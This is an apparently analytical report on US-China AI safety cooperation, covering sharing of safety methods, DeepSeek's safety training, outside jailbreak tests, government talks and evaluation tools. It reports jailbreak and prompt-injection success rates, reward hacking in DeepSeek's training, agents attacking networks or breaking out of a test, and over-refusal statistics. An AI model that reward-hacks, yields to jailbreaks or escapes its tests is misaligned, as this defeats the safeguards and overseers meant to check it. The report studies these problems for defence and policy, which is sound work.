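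More capable models can also be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. So spillover strengthens a competitor (C) and may also undo some of the risk reduction that was the reason for sharing.

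### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Governments worry about more than spillover. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI everywhere, including in dangerous directions, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It could also expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared tool.

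They rate these risks in four areas. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and good practice, including standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared hardware and software, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
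|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols do well because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's AI systems. The main worry is political, since states and companies have used international standards to favour their own interests.

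Verification confirms a claim without improving the system it concerns, and the two sides can agree in advance what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre could still see the chips and the security arrangements, or the rival could build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

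Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. Computers bought for safety research can train a dangerous model just as well, and connecting shared systems to national ones may reveal how the national ones work. But sharing also makes it easier to notice what the rival is doing, which somewhat reduces the risk that it pulls ahead unseen. Test software such as Inspect seems to expose few secrets.

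Sharing evaluations raises the problems of elicitation and specialist knowledge described above, and joint testing may give a rival access to the model itself. But the risk varies a lot with what is being tested. For example, a test for biased or false statements contains little that a government would want to hide.

None of the 16 ratings is high, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against working together on infrastructure or evaluations. The ratings are also judgements that aren't based on measurements.

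The larger limitation is that the paper does not assess the benefits. Protocols are low-risk largely because they pass on little that is new, so they may also make the rival's AI only slightly safer. An area with moderate risks could easily be the better choice if it prevented more accidents. The four areas also leave out most alignment techniques. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as adding capability, but they don't rate training methods or interpretability, where spillover may be greatest.

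### What could be published

A publisher could release almost all of a refusal dataset, which pairs dangerous requests with suitable refusals, because it teaches a model to do less. The usual side effect is that the model refuses too much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests did worse at answering harmless ones that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The publisher should therefore include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the rival may find the resulting model too annoying to use.

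The publisher should withhold some entries from the dataset. A request that quotes a working laboratory procedure reveals the procedure no matter how the model responds. Comparison data may also contain harmful answers that raters rejected. Anyone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer those answers, so the publisher should release only the refusals.

An interpretability tool could usually be published in full. A rival could use it to look for faults in its own models, which the sharer can't do if the rival keeps its weights secret. General worries about spillover are a weak reason to withhold the tool, because few interpretability findings seem to have lasted in leading models. But if researchers see that a specific finding would make training cheaper or suggest a better architecture, they could release the tool and withhold that finding.

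Only part of a test for biological misuse should be public. The publisher could describe the dangers the test covers, how it scores answers and what result should stop a release. It should not publish the detailed questions, the answer key or the best elicitation techniques, because they could help a person as well as a model. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a compromise that tests related knowledge instead of weapon-making itself.

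A rival can benefit from a test without seeing the questions. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, run the test and send the developer the result. CAISI already assesses such models. For models with secret weights, Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private while the test runs. Both sides would still have to trust the environment.

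Deciding whether to share a method is hardest in scalable oversight, the field that develops ways to oversee models stronger than their overseers. Suppose a model writes a proof too long for a person to check. A second model points to the most doubtful step, and the person judges only that step. If this works, the person can catch a stronger model's mistakes or deceptions. But the developer can also use those better judgements as the reward in training, so the same improvement in feedback teaches the first model to write better proofs.

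Ren and colleagues are sceptical of scalable oversight research as a whole. They say that people increasingly use the term for work on improving mathematical performance, and that experiments in the field commonly use datasets that measure capability. The second point is weaker than it looks, because what a dataset's questions measure doesn't settle how much an oversight method adds. A fairer experiment would keep the model fixed, plant errors in its work, and count how many the overseer catches with and without help.

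The developer could publish that experiment in full, along with the general idea and any failures, but should withhold the training recipe until it has compared the same base model with and without it. Even a large capability gain would not automatically rule out sharing. With the invented figures used for the decision rule, a method that halved the rival's risk would be worth 2 to the sharer before any risk compensation, ten times the harm from the added capability. If the rival were close to building a system that its own staff could not supervise, even a recipe with considerable spillover might be worth sharing.

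## Published methods and what rival laboratories do with them

Publishing a safety method helps only if the rival adopts it, and the decision rule includes the chance of this as *a*. Chinese laboratories' technical reports show that they read Western safety papers and build on them, but outside testers keep finding weak safeguards in many of the models these laboratories release.

### From a paper to a product

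In December 2022 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published constitutional AI, a method meant to make models harmless by having a model judge answers against written principles. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that DeepSeek had used constitutional AI for tasks that no program can mark.

After reading Anthropic's paper, DeepSeek still had the harder work of choosing a judge and writing principles for it, and Anthropic had no say in those principles. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 itself vote on answers, and it reports that this significantly improved the model in "subjective evaluations". This is capability spillover, because a method for reducing harm became a general way to improve answers.

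The next step is building the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this for R1, its first major reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. For safety, DeepSeek gathered 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. For helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers.

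Much of DeepSeek's work went into details that a first paper on a method often omits. An AI judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, so DeepSeek had it score each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. Reward models also tend to learn that longer answers are better, so DeepSeek kept the winning and losing answers similar in length overall. The safety reward covered R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer, because the reasoning can also contain harmful material.

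Another laboratory can copy all of this from the paper except the 106,000 labelled examples. It has to make its own and decide what counts as unsafe.

Guard classifiers can require very large training datasets. *TRACE* (2026), a safety test for reasoning models, lists the training data for several of them. Meta trained its first Llama Guard on 13,997 examples in 2023. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million in 2025, 85 times as many, and built the dataset in-house. Knowing how Llama Guard worked would have saved Alibaba very little of the work of building that dataset.

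The laboratory also has to pay for computing power, though this doesn't seem to have been the main limit on R1's safety training. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400. With more steps on those rewards, the model began to find answers that scored well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues describe training on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge. A published solution would be useful to American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

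DeepSeek used six public safety tests, including one that Anthropic built, and wrote 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o, an American model, graded the answers, and in a sample its grades matched those of people more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
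|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The filter in the table is the one DeepSeek describes for its own service. A list of keywords flags suspicious questions, and DeepSeek-V3 then reviews the flagged conversations against written standards and decides whether to withdraw the answer. It made an enormous difference to R1. But anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without the filter, and so gets the model that gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak questions. (The figures for the other companies' models include whatever filters those companies ran.)

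Safety also has to last from one release to the next, and at DeepSeek it declined from V3 to R1. The two share a base model, so the difference comes from post-training. R1 reasons much better and is much easier to jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. It notes that R1 lacked extensive safety training and raises the question of whether training a model to reason might weaken its safeguards.

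DeepSeek has since rebuilt much of its post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual RLHF reward model with the model being trained, which scores answers against written rubrics and needs far fewer human labels. DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models and merges their skills into one. A company that changes its methods this much has to get its safety training working again, and that may be the easiest work to postpone under pressure to release a model. The DeepSeek report's evaluation chapters cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work, but not safety.

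### What Chinese laboratories publish

Chinese laboratories also publish safety methods for others to use. DeepSeek published the full instructions for its filter's reviewer, including all 11 standards, and advised anyone who runs R1 as a service to set up a similar filter. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3Guard, which lets users choose whether borderline cases are treated as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives it the top score on eight of 14 public English tests.

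Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, studies more extreme dangers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested leading models in seven areas of risk, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. It found that no model had crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research.

The most detailed recent example comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. It worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to adapt Shanghai's framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) draws on international work such as the Singapore Consensus, and on a workshop that Concordia ran with FAR.AI, an American safety research group.

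Tse and colleagues count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw published weights. They want developers to test what an attacker could get out of an open-weight model by retraining it. Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full. They should first release a yellow model only to vetted users or keep it on their own servers, and they should not release a red model until they have re-evaluated it. The technical defence Tse and colleagues particularly trust is removing hazardous material from the training data.

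Z.ai has done at least part of this. Citing the risk of misuse, it gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to more users through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Just Security's August 2026 commentary *Test, Standardize, Restrict* claims that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation while "Chinese developers do neither". That is too sweeping, given R1's safety report and Z.ai's framework, but it is partly true of individual releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared its results with Z.ai's and found that Z.ai had reported no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking.

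A developer's own figures also need checking. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, although the model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen. Those tests measured capability, but a developer can choose flattering safety tests just as easily.

### What outside testers found

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025), one of the early independent tests of DeepSeek's models, reported that they handled openly harmful questions well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Later independent tests have found the same pattern.

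CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, measured this in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek-based agents were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

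CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights and not through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's own filter therefore did not affect the results. CAISI's 94% is close to the 85.9% DeepSeek measured for the unfiltered R1, so the company knew about the problem.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request. They then tried three jailbreaks, which took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. Each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

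The quickest of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues also used DeepSeek's official API, so its filter either did not cover the API or failed to stop the attacks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on some of the same problems. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. Attacks tailored to the model eventually worked, but they took longer than they did against other open-weight models and less time than against closed American ones.

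GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI tested it as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks. The model seems to refuse in response to openly malicious wording, which a request to exploit a flaw in a browser engine doesn't have to contain.

The safeguards of Kimi K3, a more capable model, also failed to stop offensive hacking in tests. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone gave it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about well-protected targets. The assessment also gives no refusal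 rate, so it doesn't show how Kimi K3's safeguards compare with those of other models.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) compared ten models on 1,290 security tasks. Some tasks called for an exploit or a proof of concept (a small program that shows a flaw is real), and five of the seven closed models, all American, refused all of these. The three open-weight models, all Chinese, hardly refused anything: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never.

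### Why the gap is not simply national

*CyberDualEval* can't separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effect of open weights, because all the closed models in it were American and all the open ones were Chinese. CAISI's safeguard tests have a similar problem, because CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary users face, while GLM-5.2 had only the safety training in its weights. This is a fair comparison of what a user gets, but it exaggerates the difference in how well the two countries' laboratories train their models. Open weights probably don't explain the whole difference, though, since one of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss, was also open-weight.

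*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 models as agents, including open-weight and closed models from both the United States and China. Attacks succeeded most often against Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an American open-weight model. The weaker group also included two closed models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did better than every model except the Claude models.

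Chinese models also differ a lot from one another. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The safer models were not simply the ones that refused most often.

### Why safeguards stay weak

Some Chinese developers may not know how to do better, and publishing methods helps only with that problem. Others may know how but have little to gain from it, or may focus on the harms that Chinese regulators care about.

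Missing knowledge explains part of the problem. DeepSeek could not train with its safety rewards for long without reward hacking, and every model in its jailbreak test, including the American ones, gave more unsafe answers under attack. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to resist jailbreaks completely. But missing knowledge can't explain why laboratories that can read the same papers get such different results, or why a jailbreak public since the previous model still worked on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could probably have blocked that attack by training the model on examples of it paired with refusals. It also had a filter that, by its own figures, cut R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9% to 4.3%.

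The effect of regulation is clearest in the standards DeepSeek wrote for its filter. They require answers to follow local policies and laws, and they forbid profanity, predictions of earthquakes or stock-market crashes, and advice on getting round network restrictions. The same filter can also be used for censorship. Only one of the 11 standards mentions weapons, controlled biochemicals or hacking, and it lists them alongside gambling and drugs. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company may be able to comply by filtering its own service, regardless of how its downloadable weights behave.

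This fits DeepSeek's habit of blocking openly harmful questions and leaving the weights exposed. But Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all work under the same rules, and their models differ widely. Regulation also can't explain Llama's poor result. Official priorities may be shifting too. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, now recommends that open-source developers disclose risks and state which uses they prohibit.

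Weak incentives fit the evidence best. They can differ between companies, and they explain why a developer would leave a known jailbreak unfixed or publish pages of coding results and nothing on safeguards. Refusals also annoy customers. DeepSeek's filter raised R1's refusals of plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, and the five strict American models in *CyberDualEval* turned down 157 requests even though these were for lower-risk proofs of concept. A company that competes on coding ability and price may see its rivals' strictness as a reason for customers to choose its model.

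Some developers may also allow hacking tasks because defenders need the same skills. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders used open-weight models to fight back, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Z.ai's choices are consistent with this view. It released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the danger of misuse, yet the model refused nothing in *CyberDualEval*. If users can remove refusals from downloaded weights anyway, a developer might reasonably focus on deciding who gets the model and when.

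No study has observed these decisions from inside a Chinese company, so the case for incentives rests on what the companies release and leave unfixed. If that case is right, *a* is low for methods that lose the adopter customers or take up its time. If *a* is 10% and the other invented figures stay the same, the sharer's best-case net gain falls from 0.8 to about 0.05.

Publication can still raise *a* by making safety methods easier to adopt. A rival is more likely to adopt a filter that rarely blocks harmless questions, or a training method that needs few human labels and still works when the base model changes, than a method that makes its product worse. DeepSeek took up constitutional AI because it improved the product, so a little capability spillover may lead rivals to adopt a safety method. But the adopter can then keep the improvement without the safety.

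## Scientific and official talks between the United States and China

A rival that reads a published method has to work out the missing details alone, and the publisher doesn't learn whether anyone in the rival's program takes the danger seriously. Talks can help with both. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI safety for years, and their governments resumed discussing it in 2026. The talks have produced statements, an official dialogue and a promised channel for reporting incidents, but there is little public evidence that either country has learned a safety method from them.

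### What people can tell each other

Papers mostly report what worked. An engineer who has built a guard classifier also knows which versions failed, which labels the staff kept disagreeing about and which encouraging test result turned out to be a mistake. Much of this never gets written down, because failures are hard to publish and the engineer may not see its value until somebody asks. DeepSeek did report that using its safety rewards for too long led to reward hacking. An American engineer with the same problem would probably want to ask what DeepSeek tried next.

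Talks can also settle what shared terms mean. If both countries promise to report any "loss of control", one might count an agent that ignores an order to stop, while the other counts only an agent that has copied itself onto an outside computer. The first country could easily conclude that the second was hiding accidents.

In these talks, each side also gets a sense of how worried the other is, which is part of Sheehan's case for parallel safety work. But only the participants hear what is said, and outsiders can't check it.

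### Unofficial dialogues

The best-known Track II dialogue on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists and policy experts from China, the United States and other countries. Its leading participants include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award. The group first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and on governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

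These statements show that eminent scientists from both countries can agree on which dangers matter most. They are not binding, and they describe goals more than methods. For example, a laboratory that accepts the red line on self-copying still needs a way to test for self-copying.

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a narrower dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on shared definitions of AI terms. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on this subject. He discusses why such talks should continue despite the wider rivalry and which worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks the two countries share.

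Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence whose first full edition came out in January 2025. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on it. The report doesn't recommend policies, but it gives the two countries a common vocabulary. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) to propose an agenda for official talks.

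Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, expects progress to come first on misuse by terrorists and criminals. The two governments could list the kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and the AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. On malfunctions, Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss testing methods, incident reports and release practices. Such a group could pass on far more practical knowledge than a joint statement.

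### Joint research and its obstacles

Much scientific exchange happens outside formal dialogue, when researchers write papers together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead. Even so, a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author.

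Those figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show how the recent hostility has affected collaboration. They also measure joint work, not what each side learned from it. Co-authors probably share a lot of practical knowledge, since they have to get the same experiment to work, but that knowledge can be about capability as easily as safety. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

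Researchers who want to work with a rival's scientists face checks on both the partner and the subject. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that asks academics to look for military links, check names against sanctions lists, and consult the Commerce Control List, a US list of goods and technologies subject to export controls. Export law can also apply to conversations and visits.

Visas are another obstacle. In 2020 a presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. Professional bodies can add further restrictions. In May 2019, after the US government restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the IEEE, an American engineering society that runs many conferences and journals, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, but Chinese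 researchers could reasonably worry about similar restrictions in the future.

Xiao writes that researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities for direct contact, and wants them to be able to join technical discussions without worrying that this will make later travel harder. They could meet online or in third countries, and IDAIS has already met in England and Italy. But the people with the most useful advice may be the hardest to attract, because an engineer at a leading laboratory has more secrets to protect than a professor and an employer who may object.

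### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two countries' leaders did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the talks stalled. To avoid a repeat, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each country send both senior officials and genuine technical experts.

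In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which had been running for five years by then, may have contributed to the agreement. But the United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so the agreement may have changed nothing on the American side.

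Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to see the talks as a way to spread American methods. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes his plan to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the world. Bessent also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

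The first session took place in New York in September, alongside trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 24 September, as he prepared to meet Xi in Washington, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China took the same position, as reported in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

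Within two days, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed on the American term. If the two governments can't agree on a name for the technology, they may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

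Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

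The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but mentions no agreement on guardrails or military decisions. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but for now the only evidence of the military agreement is one participant's statement.

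The governments had also promised to hold another session of the AI dialogue in November. There seems to be no public report of a separate session, so they may be counting the summit itself. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

### Warnings and safety methods

An incident channel and a transfer of safety methods serve different purposes. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company instead. Through an incident channel, Beijing could quickly learn that a test had gone wrong, that the US military was not attacking, and whom to call. Xiao's main worry about accidents is that a government with little time and little trust will mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

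A Chinese laboratory could not use the warning to stop its own agents from breaking out of a test, because it would need to know how the American agents got out and which safeguards failed. A report with those details would pass on safety knowledge but also reveal weaknesses in an American laboratory. Neither government has publicly promised to provide one.

In the decision rule, a warning mostly reduces L, the loss from an accident, while a safety method reduces p, the chance of one. Suppose warnings arrive in time for one accident in five and halve the damage in those cases. With the same invented figures as before, the expected loss falls by a tenth, from 4 to 3.6. This is less than half the benefit of a method that cuts the risk by 25%, but a warning need not make the rival's AI more capable.

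Xiao also wants the two countries to tell each other about vulnerabilities in AI systems. Sharing this information falls somewhere between giving a warning and sharing a safety method. When a tester finds a jailbreak that works on a Chinese model and reports it, the developer can use it as an example to train against. If the same jailbreak works on American models, the report may also help someone attack them.

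Before even a simple warning can get through, the company must notice the problem and tell its government, officials must decide that it is serious enough to pass on, and someone in the other capital must answer. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the plan for an alert system has no role for private companies, which would normally be the first to know about an accident with a leading model.

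Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that the two countries should name contact points, classify incidents by type and agree on emergency procedures. Sun argues that they can do this without strategic trust, as long as both accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Xiao would begin with contacts in the relevant agencies and later build a more formal crisis system around them. As of 17 November, the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

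Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but questions whether the two countries will use it effectively. One remedy would be to use it often for small incidents, so that the people on each side know each other before the first urgent call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also recommends that Washington and Beijing talk regularly before they need to.

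The official agenda includes one possible transfer of methods. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials could learn how American testers get the best performance out of a model, and American officials could learn how their Chinese counterparts collect incident reports. It is not clear that any of this has happened yet.

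### Changes in laboratories and laws

The clearest link between unofficial contact and a laboratory is Z.ai's risk framework, which drew partly on a workshop that Chinese and American safety groups ran jointly. The staged release of GLM-5.3 fits that framework, but staged release was already familiar in the United States, so Z.ai might have done the same without the workshop.

So far, no comparable published evidence shows that the official talks led a company to change a model or either country to pass a law. The Shenzhen summit looked unlikely to produce new American rules, since Trump used a speech there to oppose strong regulation. A private conversation could still have changed a laboratory's tests without anyone announcing it.

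Some of the people who speak well of the talks also help to run them. Xiao's centre co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings, and two of Bucknall's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. They know the meetings better than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to think them worthwhile. It would be stronger evidence if a company described one of its tests before and after changing it on a foreign colleague's advice.

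### Spying, delay and chips

Each side can use talks to gather intelligence. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have presented this as an advantage because the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could see the same argument as a reason not to take part. Both sides can decide beforehand what to reveal, and they can discuss how to score a test without exposing the model being tested. The risk is greater when engineers talk freely, but that is also when they are likely to learn most from each other.

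Another worry is that China might use the promise of cooperation to delay American restrictions while its companies catch up. There is little sign of this working. On 8 September, shortly before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation, a charge that Beijing rejected. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips.

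George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem as an American wish to widen the gap between the two countries. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and an American call to slow down for safety can look like one of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in a September essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so a Chinese reader could doubt that safety was his only motive.

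The chip controls may also lead China to treat safety as something to trade. Before the September talks, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted in Asia Times that they would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", because Washington would not compromise on access to technology. Her prediction was close, given how little the governments have revealed about the incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the dialogue and limit it to a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiated deal. Sheehan also opposes trading chips for safety promises.

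Chips can affect the talks even when they are off the agenda. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session, since technical experts can do little without some political confidence. The American controls of 16 November were close to what Xiao had warned against. Trump and Xi met anyway, which suggests that leaders can tolerate such restrictions, though a working group of scientists without political protection might not.

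Xiao also criticises Beijing, which has called for substantive technical discussion but has not publicly said what it wants from the dialogue. This leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda. Beijing could correct this fairly easily by naming the testing problems its laboratories would like help with and the methods they could offer in return.

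## Open-source safety tests and filter models

American and Chinese laboratories can use each other's safety tests and guard classifiers without waiting for official talks, because much of the test software and several of the classifiers are free to download. Both kinds of tool have already passed between the two countries, but a laboratory can run a test and ignore the result.

### From a prompt to a score

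The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free evaluation framework that comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. Each test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table of prompts, each with an ideal answer or grading guidance. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades that answer. Inspect logs the whole run.

One small example in Inspect's documentation tests advice on computer security:

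1. The dataset supplies a question about how to store users' passwords safely. The ideal answer is a strong "hash" such as Argon2 or bcrypt, which scrambles each password so that a thief can't easily recover it.
2. The solver adds an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would, and sends both to the model.
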